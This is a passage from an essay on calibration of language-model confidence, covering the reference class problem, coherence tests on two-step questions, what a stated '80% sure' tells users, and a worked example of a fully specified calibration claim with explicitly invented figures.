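
Buchholz (2023) is more optimistic, concluding in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that deep neural networks, which language models are built on, can overcome the problem in some predictions that use large amounts of detailed data, such as classifying images, but not in many other situations. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, and Wesley Salmon added that its definition should include every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. Traditional statistical methods have trouble meeting both recommendations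 when each case has many features, because a model with enough variables to define a narrow class will also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Deep neural networks can often fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well, and their training tends to give irrelevant features little weight.

Roth and Tolbert disagree, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same case, which wouldn't happen if training found the one right class for each case. High accuracy on new data is also an average over a distribution, so it can hide a group on which the network does badly. Mistral-7B's good overall calibration on birth dates hid errors of this kind. This result shows that a developer can't assume a deep network's confidence already accounts for the right groups. It doesn't test Buchholz's argument directly, though, because nobody had trained the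 model to predict its own accuracy.

### Testing coherence as well

Matta and colleagues argue that evaluators should also test whether a model's confidence values are consistent with one another, partly because calibration depends on the distribution of questions. For example, a model asked where the director of a certain film was born must identify the director and know the birthplace. If the question also names the director, the model only needs to know the birthplace, so its confidence should be at least as high as it was without the name.

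On two-step questions like this, a Qwen model's confidence, measured by repeated sampling, broke the rule 31% of the time. Its stated confidence broke it only 4.9% of the time, mainly because nearly all the stated values were close to the extremes. Some of the 31% is probably chance, because each sampled confidence came from only 16 runs. If the model's real confidence were 60% on both versions of a question, its measured confidence would still be higher on the two-step version about four times in ten.

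A test like this doesn't require anyone to grade the model's answers, and a clear violation is a fault whatever questions users ask. But the 31% rate was measured on only one set of questions. A model could also be perfectly coherent and still give high confidence to false answers, so coherence tests can't replace measuring calibration on a named set of questions.

### What "I am 80% sure" tells a user

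Suppose a developer has tested a model's calibration only on English trivia, and the model tells someone in Lagos "I am 80% sure" about a local tax rule. The user will probably assume that about four in five answers like this one are right, but nobody has evidence for that. Without a stated collection of questions, the user can't infer any particular success rate from the number.

The model's confidence may still help the user compare answers. In the study of open conjectures, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% confidence (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). Its confidence in those 17 was far too high, but trying them first would still have saved time. A user with several answers to check could likewise start with those the model is least confident in, provided its confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones on such questions.

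If a model's stated confidence of 80% holds only on a benchmark, the figure can be mistaken elsewhere without being dishonest. When a person gives such a figure, honesty depends on whether they really are that sure, and an honest person can be badly calibrated. The closest test for a model is whether its stated confidence fits the rest of its behavior. If it states 95% confidence but gives a different answer each time someone repeats the question, the statement is false even as a report about the model. If it states 80% confidence and gives the same answer in about 80% of runs, the statement may be accurate as a report about the model but still wrong about how often its answers to Nigerian tax questions are correct.

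The developer is more open to blame because it knows that its evidence comes from trivia questions and that users will apply the number to their own questions. Letting them do so is misleading, even if every figure it has published is true.

### A calibration claim in full

Suppose a developer wants to say, "The model is well calibrated." With invented figures, a complete version might read as follows.

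> In August 2026, the developer took one opening message from each of 3,000 randomly chosen users and kept the 1,260 that asked a question with a checkable answer. The version of the model released on August 1 answered 1,134 of these (90%) and declined the rest. It stated a confidence from 0% to 100% after each answer. Two graders who could not see the confidence checked the answers against published sources. Mean confidence was 81% and accuracy was 77%, so the model was overconfident by 4 points (95% interval: 2 to 6). Of the 310 answers given with 75–85% confidence, 76% were right (71% to 81%). In the three groups the developer chose before grading, the model was overconfident by 2 points on questions in English (−1 to 5), 14 points on questions in other languages (8 to 20), and 6 points on 90 medical questions (−3 to 15). The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.74. These results do not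 cover writing, coding or later messages in a conversation.

The revised claim omits the phrase "well calibrated" because readers can now decide whether a 4-point gap matters to them. Someone who writes in Portuguese can see that the overall figure is much too optimistic for languages other than English, and a doctor can see that 90 medical questions are too few to show whether the model is overconfident on them.

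The date and version are necessary because developers keep changing their models. For this reason, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* limits its conclusions to the recorded versions and test dates. The claim also shows that the developer discarded 1,740 of the 3,000 messages because they had no answer that the graders could check. The results therefore don't show how far to trust the model on more than half of what people asked for.

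### Are such claims too long?

An obvious objection is that hardly anyone will read a paragraph like this, while everyone understands "well calibrated". A developer can put the full version in the model's technical report and use a short one elsewhere:

> On a random sample of users' factual questions from August 2026, answers given with about 80% confidence were right 76% of the time. In languages other than English, the model was overconfident by 14 percentage points.

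Khaitan and colleagues already do this in their abstract. In a few sentences, they state who chose the conjectures and by what rule, how many the audit removed, and how confidence compared with success.

Many users won't read even two sentences, and they will trust a precise number despite a line of small print. For these users, the developer should use the test results for each language to correct the model's confidence before displaying it. If the developer can't do this reliably for some languages, it can omit the number for those languages.

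The full version is mainly for people who might check it, such as auditors, journalists, competitors and large customers. If an auditor draws a similar sample and finds the model overconfident by 15 points overall, the developer has to explain the difference. A developer who said only that the model was well calibrated could reply that the auditor used the wrong questions.
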